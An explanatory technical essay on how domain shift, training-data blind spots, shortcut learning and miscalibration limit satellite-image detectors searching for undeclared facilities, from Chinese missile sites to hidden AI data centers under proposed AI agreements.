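# Domain shift and training-data blind spots in models that detect hidden facilities

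## How a detection model searches for undeclared facilities

Many arms-control agreements require states to report certain facilities, and an undeclared site is one that a state should have reported but did not. Intelligence services and treaty monitors look for these sites in satellite images and other sensor data, but they collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Agencies therefore use detection models, or detectors, for much of the first pass. These are programs trained on labelled examples to detect whether an image or signal contains a given kind of object or event.

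A detector that works well on one country's sites can work badly on another's. Domain shift is any difference between the conditions in which the training data was collected and those in which the detector is used. A training-data blind spot is a kind of site or condition with few or no examples in the training data. Both problems are hard to notice when the facilities are hidden, because nobody has a list of hidden sites to check the detector against.

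### From labelled images to a list of candidates

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of about 90,000 km² of land along China's south-east coast, facing Taiwan. It is a convenient example because it reports counts at nearly every step. The software is old, but the order of the steps still applies.

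The first step is to collect labelled examples. Missile sites of this type have a distinctive layout from above, typically four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, often with a road joining the pads. The team took an open-source list of such sites worldwide and checked each entry against a high-resolution image. Of the 108 sites in China on the checked list, they set aside the 14 inside the search area and kept the other 94 for training. A detector also needs examples of ground without missile sites, so they cut out four more images around each site, 5 km to the north, south, east and west, where the countryside would look similar.

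The detector was a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly compares the network's output for each labelled image with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Ninety-four sites are very few for a network of this size, so the team used fine-tuning, which meant taking a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs and training it further on the missile sites. They also rotated, mirrored and shifted every image and made black-and-white copies, which gave 9,504 versions of each site and almost 900,000 positive examples. The copies trained the network to handle odd angles and off-center sites, but they added no new designs, so the positive examples still covered only 94 sites.

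The finished detector takes a small square of imagery, called a tile, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer match to the training sites. The team cut the search area into 19.7 million overlapping tiles, each 256 m on a side, and kept the 9,278 that scored at or above a threshold of 0.99.

A tile that scores 0.99 can have well under a 99 percent chance of containing a missile site, because sites are much rarer in the real landscape than in the training set. The training set had one site for every four harmless images, while the landscape had 16 sites in nearly 20 million tiles. When sites are this rare, even a very low error rate produces many more false alarms than finds. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a detector with 99 percent average accuracy, scanning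 half-meter imagery in small overlapping tiles, would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 km².

Because the tiles overlap, a real site usually triggers detections in several of them. A second program therefore grouped neighboring detections, dropped any that stood alone, and ranked the groups by strength. This left 2,079 candidates covering about 136 km², which cut the area a person had to review by a factor of 660.

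In the last step, human reviewers went down the ranked list on a web page and accepted or rejected each candidate. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery finished in 42 minutes on average. Three students with several hundred hours of imagery work had searched the region by eye, and they took about 57 hours to cover the same land, or 81 times as long. The detector mainly saved time, since the novices found 85.9 percent of the real sites on average and the students found 85.4 percent.

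### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Those percentages are recall, the share of real sites that a search finds. A missed site is a false negative, and a harmless place flagged as a site is a false positive. Cannaday and colleagues searched the same stretch of coast again with a newer network trained on 101 Chinese sites. They added smaller detectors for the parts of a missile site (launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles) to remove weak candidates. The table gives their counts, before any human review, for four versions of the search, each with 16 real sites to find.

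| Version of the search | Sites found | False negatives | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 0 | 338 | 100% |
| With part detectors, no site lost | 16 | 0 | 39 | 100% |
| With part detectors, best balance of the two errors | 15 | 1 | 11 | 93.75% |
| With part detectors, fewest errors in total | 13 | 3 | 8 | 81.25% |

The second row improves on the first without losing any real sites, because the part detectors added information. After that, cutting false positives from 39 to 11 lost one real site, and cutting them from 11 to 8 lost two more.

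Changing the threshold on a single detector involves the same trade-off as changing how detectors are combined. A lower threshold lets through more real sites but also more harmless ground. When Marcum and colleagues tested their detector on labelled Chinese images, recall was 96.7 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 94.5 percent at 0.99. They still chose 0.99 because they expected the lower threshold to give reviewers too many false positives.

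Where to set the threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, which a total error count doesn't reflect. The version in the bottom row of the table has 11 errors and the one above it has 12, so ranking by total errors favors the version that misses three missile sites over the version that misses one. Cannaday and colleagues note that people searching for very rare objects often prefer to accept more false positives in return for higher recall. The novices in the earlier search spent little more than a second on each candidate, so reviewing 300 extra false positives would have taken them only a few minutes. False positives become more serious once a flagged site leads to an inspection request or a public accusation.

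The team tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and methods, and it could tell which ones lost no sites because it knew where all 16 were. Someone looking for undeclared sites would not know this, so they could not use it to pick the second row of the table over the fourth.

A search can also lose a site after the detector has found it. In the 2017 search, all six reviewers (the four novices and two people with long experience) missed the same site because it was removed before they could see it. The detector had given the site a score of 0.99999, but no neighboring tile passed the threshold, so the grouping program treated the detection as a stray and discarded it. Marcum and colleagues could trace the cause because the site was already on their list.

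### Chinese sites in training and in testing

The missile search is good evidence that a detector can find new sites in a region it has no examples from, provided its examples come from the same country. A stronger result is that the detector also found a site with an unusual layout. Students searching by eye discovered two sites that were missing from the open-source list, and one of them had its pads in a semicircle, unlike any other site in the Chinese collection. The detector flagged that site too, and five of the six reviewers accepted it.

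But the training and test sites were all in China, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work elsewhere. The human searchers' reference pictures were also Chinese. Marcum and colleagues had 2,209 checked sites from around the world, including 357 in Egypt and 230 in Russia, but they don't report testing the China-trained detector on any of the sites outside China.

The researchers trained on China alone because sites around the world varied a good deal in shape, materials and surroundings, and because they wanted to see how well a small training set would work. In tests on labelled images, the China detector, using less than a twentieth as many examples, averaged 98.2 percent accuracy, against 96.4 percent for a detector trained and tested on the worldwide collection. The researchers suggest that country-specific detectors may work better where sites look different from place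 to place. The two results are hard to compare, because each detector had its own test set and the Chinese one was more uniform. The China figure also varied by 2.8 points from one test split to the next, which is more than the gap between the two detectors. The approach is useful only to someone who already has several dozen confirmed sites in the country of interest.

Two smaller exclusions also limit the result. The team excluded 361 valid missile sites from the worldwide collection because they were too large to fit in a tile, so the training data had no examples of sites that large. The team also left about 5,100 km² of mostly rural land unsearched because the available images were too coarse, although no known site lay there.

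This division of labor between software and analyst is ordinary practice in 2026. In Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone feeds and analysts check the labels, according to CSIS. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, 85 to 90 percent of the contracts in one commercial analytics program use some form of AI, an official said in Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. One contract in that program covers aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites around the world, with results due within hours of the satellite pass (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*).

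### What changes when the site is undeclared

Compliance monitoring means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement. Finding undeclared sites is one part of it, and that task lacks most of the conditions that made the missile search manageable.

The first difficulty is getting labelled examples, because a state that hides a facility supplies no labelled pictures of it. The monitor has to train the model on sites the state did declare, or on sites in other countries, and hope that the hidden ones look similar. Missile sites are an easy case, since the open-source collection included 60 in Iran and 54 in North Korea.

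Rarity also makes recall harder to measure. With only 16 sites in 90,000 km², a single miss changes recall by about six percentage points, and a state violating an agreement might have only one or two undeclared sites. Calculating recall also requires the number of real sites, which nobody outside the state knows when the sites are undeclared. Marcum and colleagues were confident in their total of 16 because two separate kinds of search had found the same sites. Even so, the count would exclude any site that was missing from the list and that every searcher overlooked.

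Missed facilities are harder to notice than false alarms. An analyst who sees a false positive can reject it, request a sharper image or send the example back for retraining, but a false negative produces the same output as an empty field. If a detector loses half its recall when used in a different country, the list of candidates may simply get shorter, which is also what a monitor would see if the state were complying with its commitments.

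### Data centers as the thing to be found

The AI agreements that would need this kind of monitoring are still proposals. The United States and China opened a dialogue on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. It covers methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The two presidents also agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

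Researchers have worked out in some detail how a monitor might verify limits on AI development, and their plans often include a search for undeclared data centers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows wording from Cold War arms control. Each side would check on the other with its own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing, and would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring. According to the commentary on the draft, these methods would not catch every dangerous violation, and insiders would also have channels to report them. The commentary cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of satellite images and documents from member states in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

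Other proposals also treat imagery as one source among several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines satellite and infrared images, inspections of suspect sites, and records from data-center equipment suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats detecting hidden computing capacity as a sub-problem of verification. It concludes that a facility with the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be hard to hide, but that nobody could rule out a hidden one with full confidence.

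Some of the existing satellite work on data centers addresses the easier problem of checking a known project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two projects, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, with company announcements, and found that the images did not always match the announcements. A search for an undeclared data center starts without a location, and the target has no feature as distinctive as a ring of launch pads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that satellites could detect data-center construction with less than a year of preparation. It also judges that the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones and may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling equipment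 is perhaps the best clue.

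## What domain shift is, and how a blind spot differs from it

A detector can fail in a new country for several reasons, and the reason determines what a monitor can do about it. If the country has more desert than the training images did, the monitor may be able to correct for that with data it already has, but it needs new examples if the country builds a kind of site that appears nowhere in those images. Machine-learning researchers distinguish these cases by which probabilities differ between the source domain (the conditions the training data came from) and the target domain (the conditions in which the detector has to work).

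### Which probabilities change

Let x stand for an image and y for the right answer, "site" or "no site". Then p(x) is the probability of meeting an image with a given appearance, p(y) is the overall proportion of sites and non-sites, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer for an image with that appearance. The probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular answer splits in two ways:

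p(x, y) = p(y|x) × p(x) = p(x|y) × p(y)

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines three simple kinds of shift. In each, one factor changes and the factor it multiplies stays fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a monitor might train a detector on missile sites in green farmland and then use it to search a desert. Bare ground is far more common there, but a ring of launch pads still indicates a missile site. The detector may still do worse, because few of its training images looked like the desert ones. Satellite images are especially prone to this kind of shift. Street photographs from any country usually have ground at the bottom and sky at the top, but satellite images have no fixed layout, and their appearance varies with haze, climate and land use. Qin and Liu (2022), in *A Review of Landcover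 Classification with Very-High Resolution Remotely Sensed Optical Images*, note that each satellite image could count as its own domain.

In prevalence shift, also known as label shift or prior shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Sites and harmless ground each look the same as before, but their proportions differ. The Chinese missile search was an extreme case, since sites were far rarer in the landscape than in the training set. Suppose a score of 0.99 was an accurate probability in the training mix, which means odds of 99 to 1. The odds of a site in the training set were 1 to 4 before seeing the image, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by 396. The landscape had 16 sites in 19.7 million tiles. If each site occupies one tile, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 3,100 there.

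Pure prevalence shift doesn't change recall, because real sites look the same as they did in training. It only changes the share of flagged tiles that contain real sites. Prevalence shift is also the easiest kind to correct, because the correction depends only on the label, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains. But the correction requires the proportion of sites in the target country, and a monitor looking for undeclared sites can only guess at that.

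In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same appearance calls for a different label. A large windowless building with rows of chillers might nearly always be a data center in one country but often be a refrigerated warehouse in another. Changing a definition has the same effect. If an agreement lowers the size at which states must report a facility, some buildings become reportable without looking any different. Qin and Liu describe similar mismatches between public collections of labelled satellite images. Some count buildings as part of a general urban class and others label them separately, so a model trained on one collection gives wrong answers by another's definitions.

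Kouw and Loog point out that correcting for concept shift requires labelled examples from the target domain, because p(y|x) can't be estimated without images paired with their labels. Sometimes an extra measurement removes the problem. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. Accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. For buildings that look alike from above, the extra measurement might be a thermal image or a record of electricity use.

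The fourth case, a training-data blind spot in the strict sense, is a kind of site that exists in the target domain but not in the training data, such as a data center inside an old mine when every training example stands in the open. For images of that kind, p(x) is zero in the source domain and above zero in the target domain. This change in p(x) could technically count as covariate shift, but the usual remedy for covariate shift doesn't work on it.

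### Recall by type of site

The following example uses invented numbers. A detector searches for data centers of three types, and its recall varies considerably by type. The target country has the same three types in different proportions.

| Type of site (invented) | Recall | Share of sites at home | Share of sites abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop cooling | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Ground-level chillers | 90% | 40% | 20% |
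| No visible cooling | 20% | 10% | 60% |

Overall recall is the average of the three figures, weighted by how common each type is:

Home: 0.50 × 95% + 0.40 × 90% + 0.10 × 20% = 85.5%

Abroad: 0.20 × 95% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.60 × 20% = 49%

The same detector has the same recall on each type of site in both countries. A monitor that knew only the overall home figure would expect to miss about one site in seven in the other country but would miss about half. The detector was already weak on sites without visible cooling at home, but those sites were too rare there to lower the average much. Recall for each type is therefore more useful than overall recall to anyone planning to use a detector in another country, although it carries over only if each type looks the same there.

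### Reweighting, and where it stops working

The calculation for the target country is a simple case of reweighting, or importance weighting, which is the standard correction for covariate shift. Each source example gets a weight:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Each source image x gets the weight w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x), so an image twice as common abroad as at home counts double. Averaging the detector's errors over the source examples with these weights gives its expected error in the target domain. A developer can also use the weights during training to favour images that are more common abroad than at home. The method needs images from the target country but not their labels, because it assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both places.

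In the invented example, the weights for the three types are 0.4, 0.5 and 6. Applying them to the home results gives 49 percent, the correct figure for abroad. Real images contain millions of pixels, so estimating how common each possible image is would be hopeless. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) instead lets users define groups of examples they think matter, like the rows of the table, and computes weights for those groups. In its tests, the resulting estimates of target performance were up to three times as accurate as those from ordinary reweighting. The gain was largest when the groups captured everything relevant that had changed, but a user may not be able to tell whether they do.

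Large weights make the estimate depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose 10 of the 100 sites in the home test set have no visible cooling, and the detector finds two of them. If those ten sites carry 60 percent of the weight in the estimated detection rate abroad, finding one more would raise the estimate from 49 to 55 percent. Kouw and Loog give a mathematical example in which both domains follow bell curves with the same center. When the target's variance is more than twice the source's, the variance of the weights is infinite, and one example is likely to get nearly all the weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising the weights to a small power, which moves them closer to 1. This makes the result more stable but corrects less of the shift, and the best power depends on things the user doesn't know, including how severe the shift is.

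Reweighting fails when p_source(x) is zero, because the weight would require dividing by zero and there is no source example to attach it to. *Stratified Learning* (2021) formally requires that every x that can occur in the target domain also be able to occur in the source domain. This condition separates shifts that existing data can correct from blind spots. When it doesn't hold, Chen and colleagues explain, the weighted average leaves out the new examples, and collecting more source data doesn't bring it closer to the true figure.

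Now add a fourth type to the invented example. Suppose 30 percent of the sites abroad use a design that no training image shows, and the other 70 percent keep the 20/20/60 mix. If r is the detector's recall on the new design, then:

Overall recall abroad = 0.70 × 49% + 0.30 × r

The result lies between 34.3 percent, if the detector misses every site of the new design, and 64.3 percent, if it finds them all. Reweighting would still give 49 percent. The value of r isn't necessarily low, since the Chinese missile detector found the one site with a semicircular layout. But a monitor can't calculate r in advance, and it doesn't know the 30 percent figure either.

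Cai and colleagues showed the practical difference in an experiment, again on predicting employment. In one version, the training data included all ages but too many people aged 25 or under. Accuracy on the general population was 69 percent, and reweighting the existing data raised it to 80 percent. In the other version, the training data contained nobody over 25. Accuracy was 66 percent, and the data had no older people to give more weight to. The researchers collected samples from all ages and trained a new model, which reached 73 percent.

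With images the line is less sharp, because no two are identical and accuracy depends on how close the nearest training examples are. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from four heights above the horizon. With the same amount of training data in every test, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. A type of site with only two or three training examples is in practice a blind spot too, since any estimate of its recall would rest on so few.

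### A bound with a term nobody can measure

A monitor would ideally have a guarantee that a detector's error abroad stays below some figure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known result of this type. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (divergence between domains) + λ

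The source error is the share of source images that the detector gets wrong, and a developer can measure it on labelled source images.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of images differ in ways this type of detector can register. Two detectors of this type may disagree at different rates on home and foreign images, and the divergence is twice the largest difference in rates that any such pair produces. The definition doesn't depend on correct answers, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. In practice a developer marks every home image 0 and every foreign image 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, the domains are similar by this measure. Ben-David and colleagues note that this gives only a lower limit on the divergence. A guarantee needs an upper limit, which is too hard to compute for the classifiers they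 used.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, at home plus abroad, that any single detector of this type can achieve. A small λ means that some detector would work well in both places, so training at home has a chance of finding it. If λ is large, no detector of this type works well in both. For example, if data centers and warehouses look identical from above, no amount of training on such images will separate them.

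Measuring λ involves measuring an error rate in the target domain, which requires labelled images from that domain. Unlabelled images aren't enough, because buildings that look identical in two countries can serve different purposes. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to borrow a detector from another domain. In their experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible. This was reasonable because praise for a book and praise for a frying pan use many of the same words. A monitor could similarly argue that λ is small for missile batteries, because they need spaced-out launch pads in any country. This argument is harder to make for data centers, and nobody can check it for undeclared sites.

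Later theory has not removed this difficulty. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a term based on how many errors one domain's true labels would produce in the other, but calculating that term also requires the target's true labels. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, tabulate several dozen results of this kind, and most contain a term that can't be calculated from the available data. A developer also can't safely assume that λ stays small. Some training methods lower the divergence by making home and foreign images look alike to the detector, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that λ can grow substantially in the process.

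The bound is also less useful here because it limits total error, not missed sites. A detector that flagged nothing in the Chinese search would have had an error rate below one in a million and a recall of zero. Kouw and Loog give the example of breast-cancer screening, where a classifier that always answers "healthy" has a low error rate but misses every patient with cancer. Applying the bound only to images of sites would turn the error into a miss rate, but then even estimating the divergence would require images of the undeclared sites.

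### Shortcut learning

Training rewards any feature that separates the labelled examples, whether or not it belongs to the object. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the object in the training data, such as the ground around it. The model passes tests on similar data but fails where that feature changes. A data-center detector could learn to respond to the business parks and wide access roads around its training sites, and then miss a data center beside a steelworks.

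The best-documented case is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. It has been a standard test for more than 25 years, and networks now identify about 99 percent of its vehicles correctly. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes part of that success to how the images were collected. Vehicle type is correlated with background, so networks predict the vehicle type better than chance from patches of ground with no vehicle in them.

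Shaya measured the effect by blanking out the middle of every MSTAR image, in both training and testing, which left a narrow frame of ground. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, the newer set with 40 civilian vehicles and five scenes, accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. The position of the blank square might have revealed the vehicle type, so Shaya also trained a network on the position alone, and it scored only 5.2 percent.

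In the next test, researchers trained networks on two simple scenes and tried them on three cluttered ones. The table shows accuracy on new images from the training scenes and on the unfamiliar, cluttered scenes.

| What the network received | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes without the background than with it, so the background was misleading. But removing it recovered only eight points of a 74-point drop, so most of the loss must have other causes, although the "vehicle only" images were squares that still included some ground around the vehicle. The network's task in these tests was also to identify the vehicle in an image, which is different from finding a rare site in a landscape, so the percentages don't apply to satellite searches.

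Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 91.3 percent on whole ATRNet-STAR images, almost the same as the first network's 90.8 percent. With the vehicle removed, it scored 67.5 percent, about four points more than the first network, which suggests it relied more heavily on the background. The comparison covers only one pretrained model and one training recipe.

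Developers can reduce the risk by choosing their harmless examples carefully. The missile-site team's harmless images came from land near each site, so the countryside was little help in telling the two classes apart. Shortcut learning can also make a detector fail even when λ is small. A detector that relied on the launch pads might work in both countries, but training can produce one that relies on the surroundings if they separate the home examples equally well.

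### High confidence on unfamiliar images

A detector's score often doesn't move towards the middle of its range when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The network multiplies each feature it has learned to respond to by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A strongly positive total gives a score near 1, and a strongly negative total gives a score near 0. No step compares the image with the training data. An unfamiliar building that lacks every feature of the known sites can therefore score close to 0, and if the search shows reviewers only the highest-scoring tiles, nobody will look at it.

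One of Shaya's results suggests that better coverage of familiar types can lower accuracy on the others. When the closest training images for every vehicle type were 45 degrees from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few still had the 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned most of their images to the well-covered types. If the same happens with buildings, adding thousands of ordinary warehouses to the training data could make a model more likely to mistake an unusual data center for a warehouse.

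A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. Developers usually calibrate a model after training, using labelled images it was not trained on. They often use temperature scaling, which means dividing the network's raw scores by a single number chosen to make the confidence fit those images. The images normally come from the source domain, so the calibration may not hold in other domains.

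*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 420 models stayed calibrated across eight tasks under real shifts, such as photographs from new places and medical scans from different machines. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and combining several models helped further. For single models, adding a few irrelevant pictures to the calibration set also helped, and photographs of textures worked even for medical scans.

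Fine-tuning and combining models also improved calibration on the source domain, but adding the irrelevant pictures sometimes made it substantially worse there. If a monitor has labelled examples only from home, a method that helps abroad may therefore look harmful in every test the monitor can run. The study also measured averages over whole test sets. In a search for rare sites, harmless ground would dominate such an average, so a detector could be well calibrated overall while giving every site of a new design a score near zero. Temperature scaling would make those scores less extreme but would not change the order of the tiles, so a site near the bottom of the ranked list would stay there.

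## Shift in satellite images: places, sensors and seasons

Researchers have measured domain shift in satellite images many times, mostly on ordinary subjects such as farmland, roads and houses. They usually train a model on images from one region, test it on new images from the same region, and then test it on images from another region without further training (a zero-shot test). The score almost always falls in the other region. The size of the drop depends on the task and the two regions, and sometimes as much on which metric the researchers report.

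### From Europe to the United States

In *IMACS*, Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to sort satellite images into seven kinds of land use, such as industrial, residential and freeway. The network trained on EuroSAT, a collection of images of European cities, scored 93.3 percent on new images from that collection but 38.7 percent on American images. The network trained on UC Merced, an American collection, scored 95.1 percent on American images and 23.1 percent on European ones. Random guessing would score about 14 percent.

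To find the cause, the researchers divided images into 16 squares and blurred out squares to see how much each one contributed to a network's answer. The European network relied heavily on trees and grass as a sign of housing, which looks like shortcut learning, and it mislabelled green American scenes as "residential". The American network responded to more features, including angled rooflines, residential streets and small buildings next to greenery.

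The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from geography. EuroSAT's pixels are 10 m across, so a house fills roughly one pixel, and greenery may be most of what a network can detect in a suburb. The American images are sharp enough to show the slope of a roof. The 38.7 percent therefore reflects a change in both continent and image type, which makes it a poor estimate of what happens when only the country changes. A monitor could easily face both changes, though, because it has to use whatever satellite covers the target country.

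### Surroundings, design and proportions

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, tried to separate the causes of geographic shift. They used photographs that people had taken at ground level and posted on Flickr, so their percentages don't carry over to satellite images, but the distinctions they drew are still useful. They divided each image into the object itself, f, and the background, b. They then assumed that, for a given kind of object, the background doesn't depend on how the object looks:

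p(x, y) = p(b|y) × p(f|y) × p(y)

Each factor can change between regions. Context shift is a change in p(b|y), where the same kind of object has different surroundings, such as a data center among rice fields when the detector was trained on business parks. Design shift is a change in p(f|y), where people build the object differently, such as a data center with a type of cooling system missing from the training data. A change in the last factor, p(y), is the prevalence shift described in the previous section.

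Kalluri and colleagues call the independence assumption a simplification, and it is doubtful for buildings. A data center in a desert probably needs different cooling equipment from one beside a cold river, so the design would change with the surroundings.

In the main test, a network identified 205 kinds of place, such as kitchens and railway stations. A network trained on American photographs scored 56.4 percent on new American ones, 36.3 percent on Asian ones and 32.2 percent on African ones. The researchers then removed most of the prevalence shift by keeping 200 to 300 images of each category and dropping categories that had too few. The drop in score from American to Asian photographs shrank from 20.1 points to 12.9. In a second test, on 600 kinds of object, it shrank from 19.4 points to 15.4. Differences in how common each category was therefore explain roughly a third of the first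 drop and a fifth of the second. These shares are approximate because the researchers dropped about a quarter of the categories.

Kalluri and colleagues' examples show losses from both context and design, though they didn't divide the rest of the loss between the two. The American network relied on the background in one Asian kitchen and labelled it an art studio. In another image, it located an oil lamp correctly but labelled it a bouquet. The drop was smallest for food, since ice cream and bottled water look much the same everywhere.

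### Two ways to count the loss

In *Road Mapping in Low Data Environments with OpenStreetMap*, Kamalu and Choi (2020) used real satellite images of Kenya and Peru, all at 30 cm resolution. Their networks sorted roads into three classes (major roads, minor roads and two-track dirt roads), so random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| | Tested in Kenya | Tested in Peru |
|---|---|---|
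| Trained in Kenya | 80% | 46% |
| Trained in Peru | 60% | 67% |

The network trained in Kenya scored 34 points lower in Peru than it did at home, while the network trained in Peru scored only 7 points lower in Kenya. Kamalu and Choi suggest that Kenya's images may contain country-specific signals, and that what a network learns in Peru may be more general.

The loss is almost equal in both directions when each network is compared with the local one instead. In Peru the Kenyan network scored 21 points below the Peruvian one, and in Kenya the Peruvian network scored 20 points below the Kenyan one. The Kenyan test was easier, as the Kenyan network scored 13 points higher in Kenya than the Peruvian network did in Peru. The Kenyan network therefore moved to a harder test, and the Peruvian network moved to an easier one.

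A monitor needs both comparisons. The drop from the home score shows how much a test at home would have overstated the model's performance, and the gap to a local network shows how much performance the monitor loses by having no labelled examples from the target country. The protocol in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) is designed to measure this gap. For each of Africa, South Asia and South America, it compares a model trained only on that region with one trained on all other regions and one trained on all the data.

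The exact sizes of the Kenyan and Peruvian gaps are uncertain because the transfer tests used equal numbers of each road type, while the home tests seem to have used the natural mix, in which Kenya had 20 minor roads for every major one. Transfer direction also mattered in GeoNet, whichever comparison one uses. The American network scored 13 points below the local one in Asia, and the Asian network 35 points below the local one in America. Part of that difference may come from the Asian training labels, which Kalluri and colleagues took from Flickr users' tags.

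Kamalu and Choi also covered up parts of the Kenyan images. Networks guessing the type of road scored 77 percent from the road alone, 79 percent from the surroundings alone, and about 80 percent from the whole image. They suspected that dependence on the surroundings would hurt transfer, since landscapes vary so much between countries. It would also be a weakness in a search for hidden facilities, because a state can choose where to build them.

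### Newer networks, the same satellite

All of these experiments used network designs from 2017 or earlier, or modest amounts of satellite data, so better models might have solved the problem since. Çağlar and Temizel (2026) tested this in *BELDE* with 17 model configurations and more than a million labelled images of Europe. Each model assigned every pixel to one of seven kinds of land cover: trees, shrubs, grass, crops, built-up land, barren land or water. The researchers then ran the models, without further training, on images of California and Nevada and of the Republic of Korea.

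All the images came from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission that photographs most of the world's land at 10 m resolution. The same software prepared the images for all three regions, and the labels used the same seven definitions. This removes the mixture of causes that makes the IMACS figures hard to interpret.

The main score in the study is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct:

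F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Çağlar and Temizel calculated F1 for each of the seven classes and averaged the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The highest average F1 was 83.0 percent in Europe, 66.4 percent in California and Nevada, and 58.3 percent in Korea. The next table gives the scores of EfficientFormer-L7, which scored highest in Europe.

| Score | Europe | California and Nevada | Korea |
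|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels labelled correctly | 88.3% | 64.9% | 81.9% |
| Recall, averaged over classes | 83.6% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| F1, averaged over classes | 83.0% | 66.2% | 58.3% |

The model transferred fairly well to Korea and badly to the American West in terms of pixel accuracy, but its recall was lower in Korea. Trees cover 59 percent of the Korean images, compared with 35 percent of the European ones, and the model was already very good at identifying trees. It could label most of Korea correctly while missing much of the rarer classes. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for someone searching for rare objects, even when it is measured in the target country.

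Recall fell either because the classes look different in Korea or because the labels mean something slightly different there. The different mix of land cover can't be the cause, because prevalence shift alone doesn't change the recall for each class. The labels came from a global map derived from Sentinel-2 images, so the test measures agreement with that map, and errors in the map could account for some of the fall.

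The choice of model had little effect on the size of the loss. All 17 configurations lost between 23 and 27 points of F1 in Korea and between 14 and 18 in California and Nevada. A model with 100 million adjustable weights beat one with 2.6 million by about 5 points in Europe and 7 in Korea, so the larger model was still the better choice abroad. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports the same general pattern, a strong correlation between models' performance on data like their training data and their performance under shift. Such a correlation helps a monitor choose between models, but it doesn't indicate how much performance the chosen one will lose.

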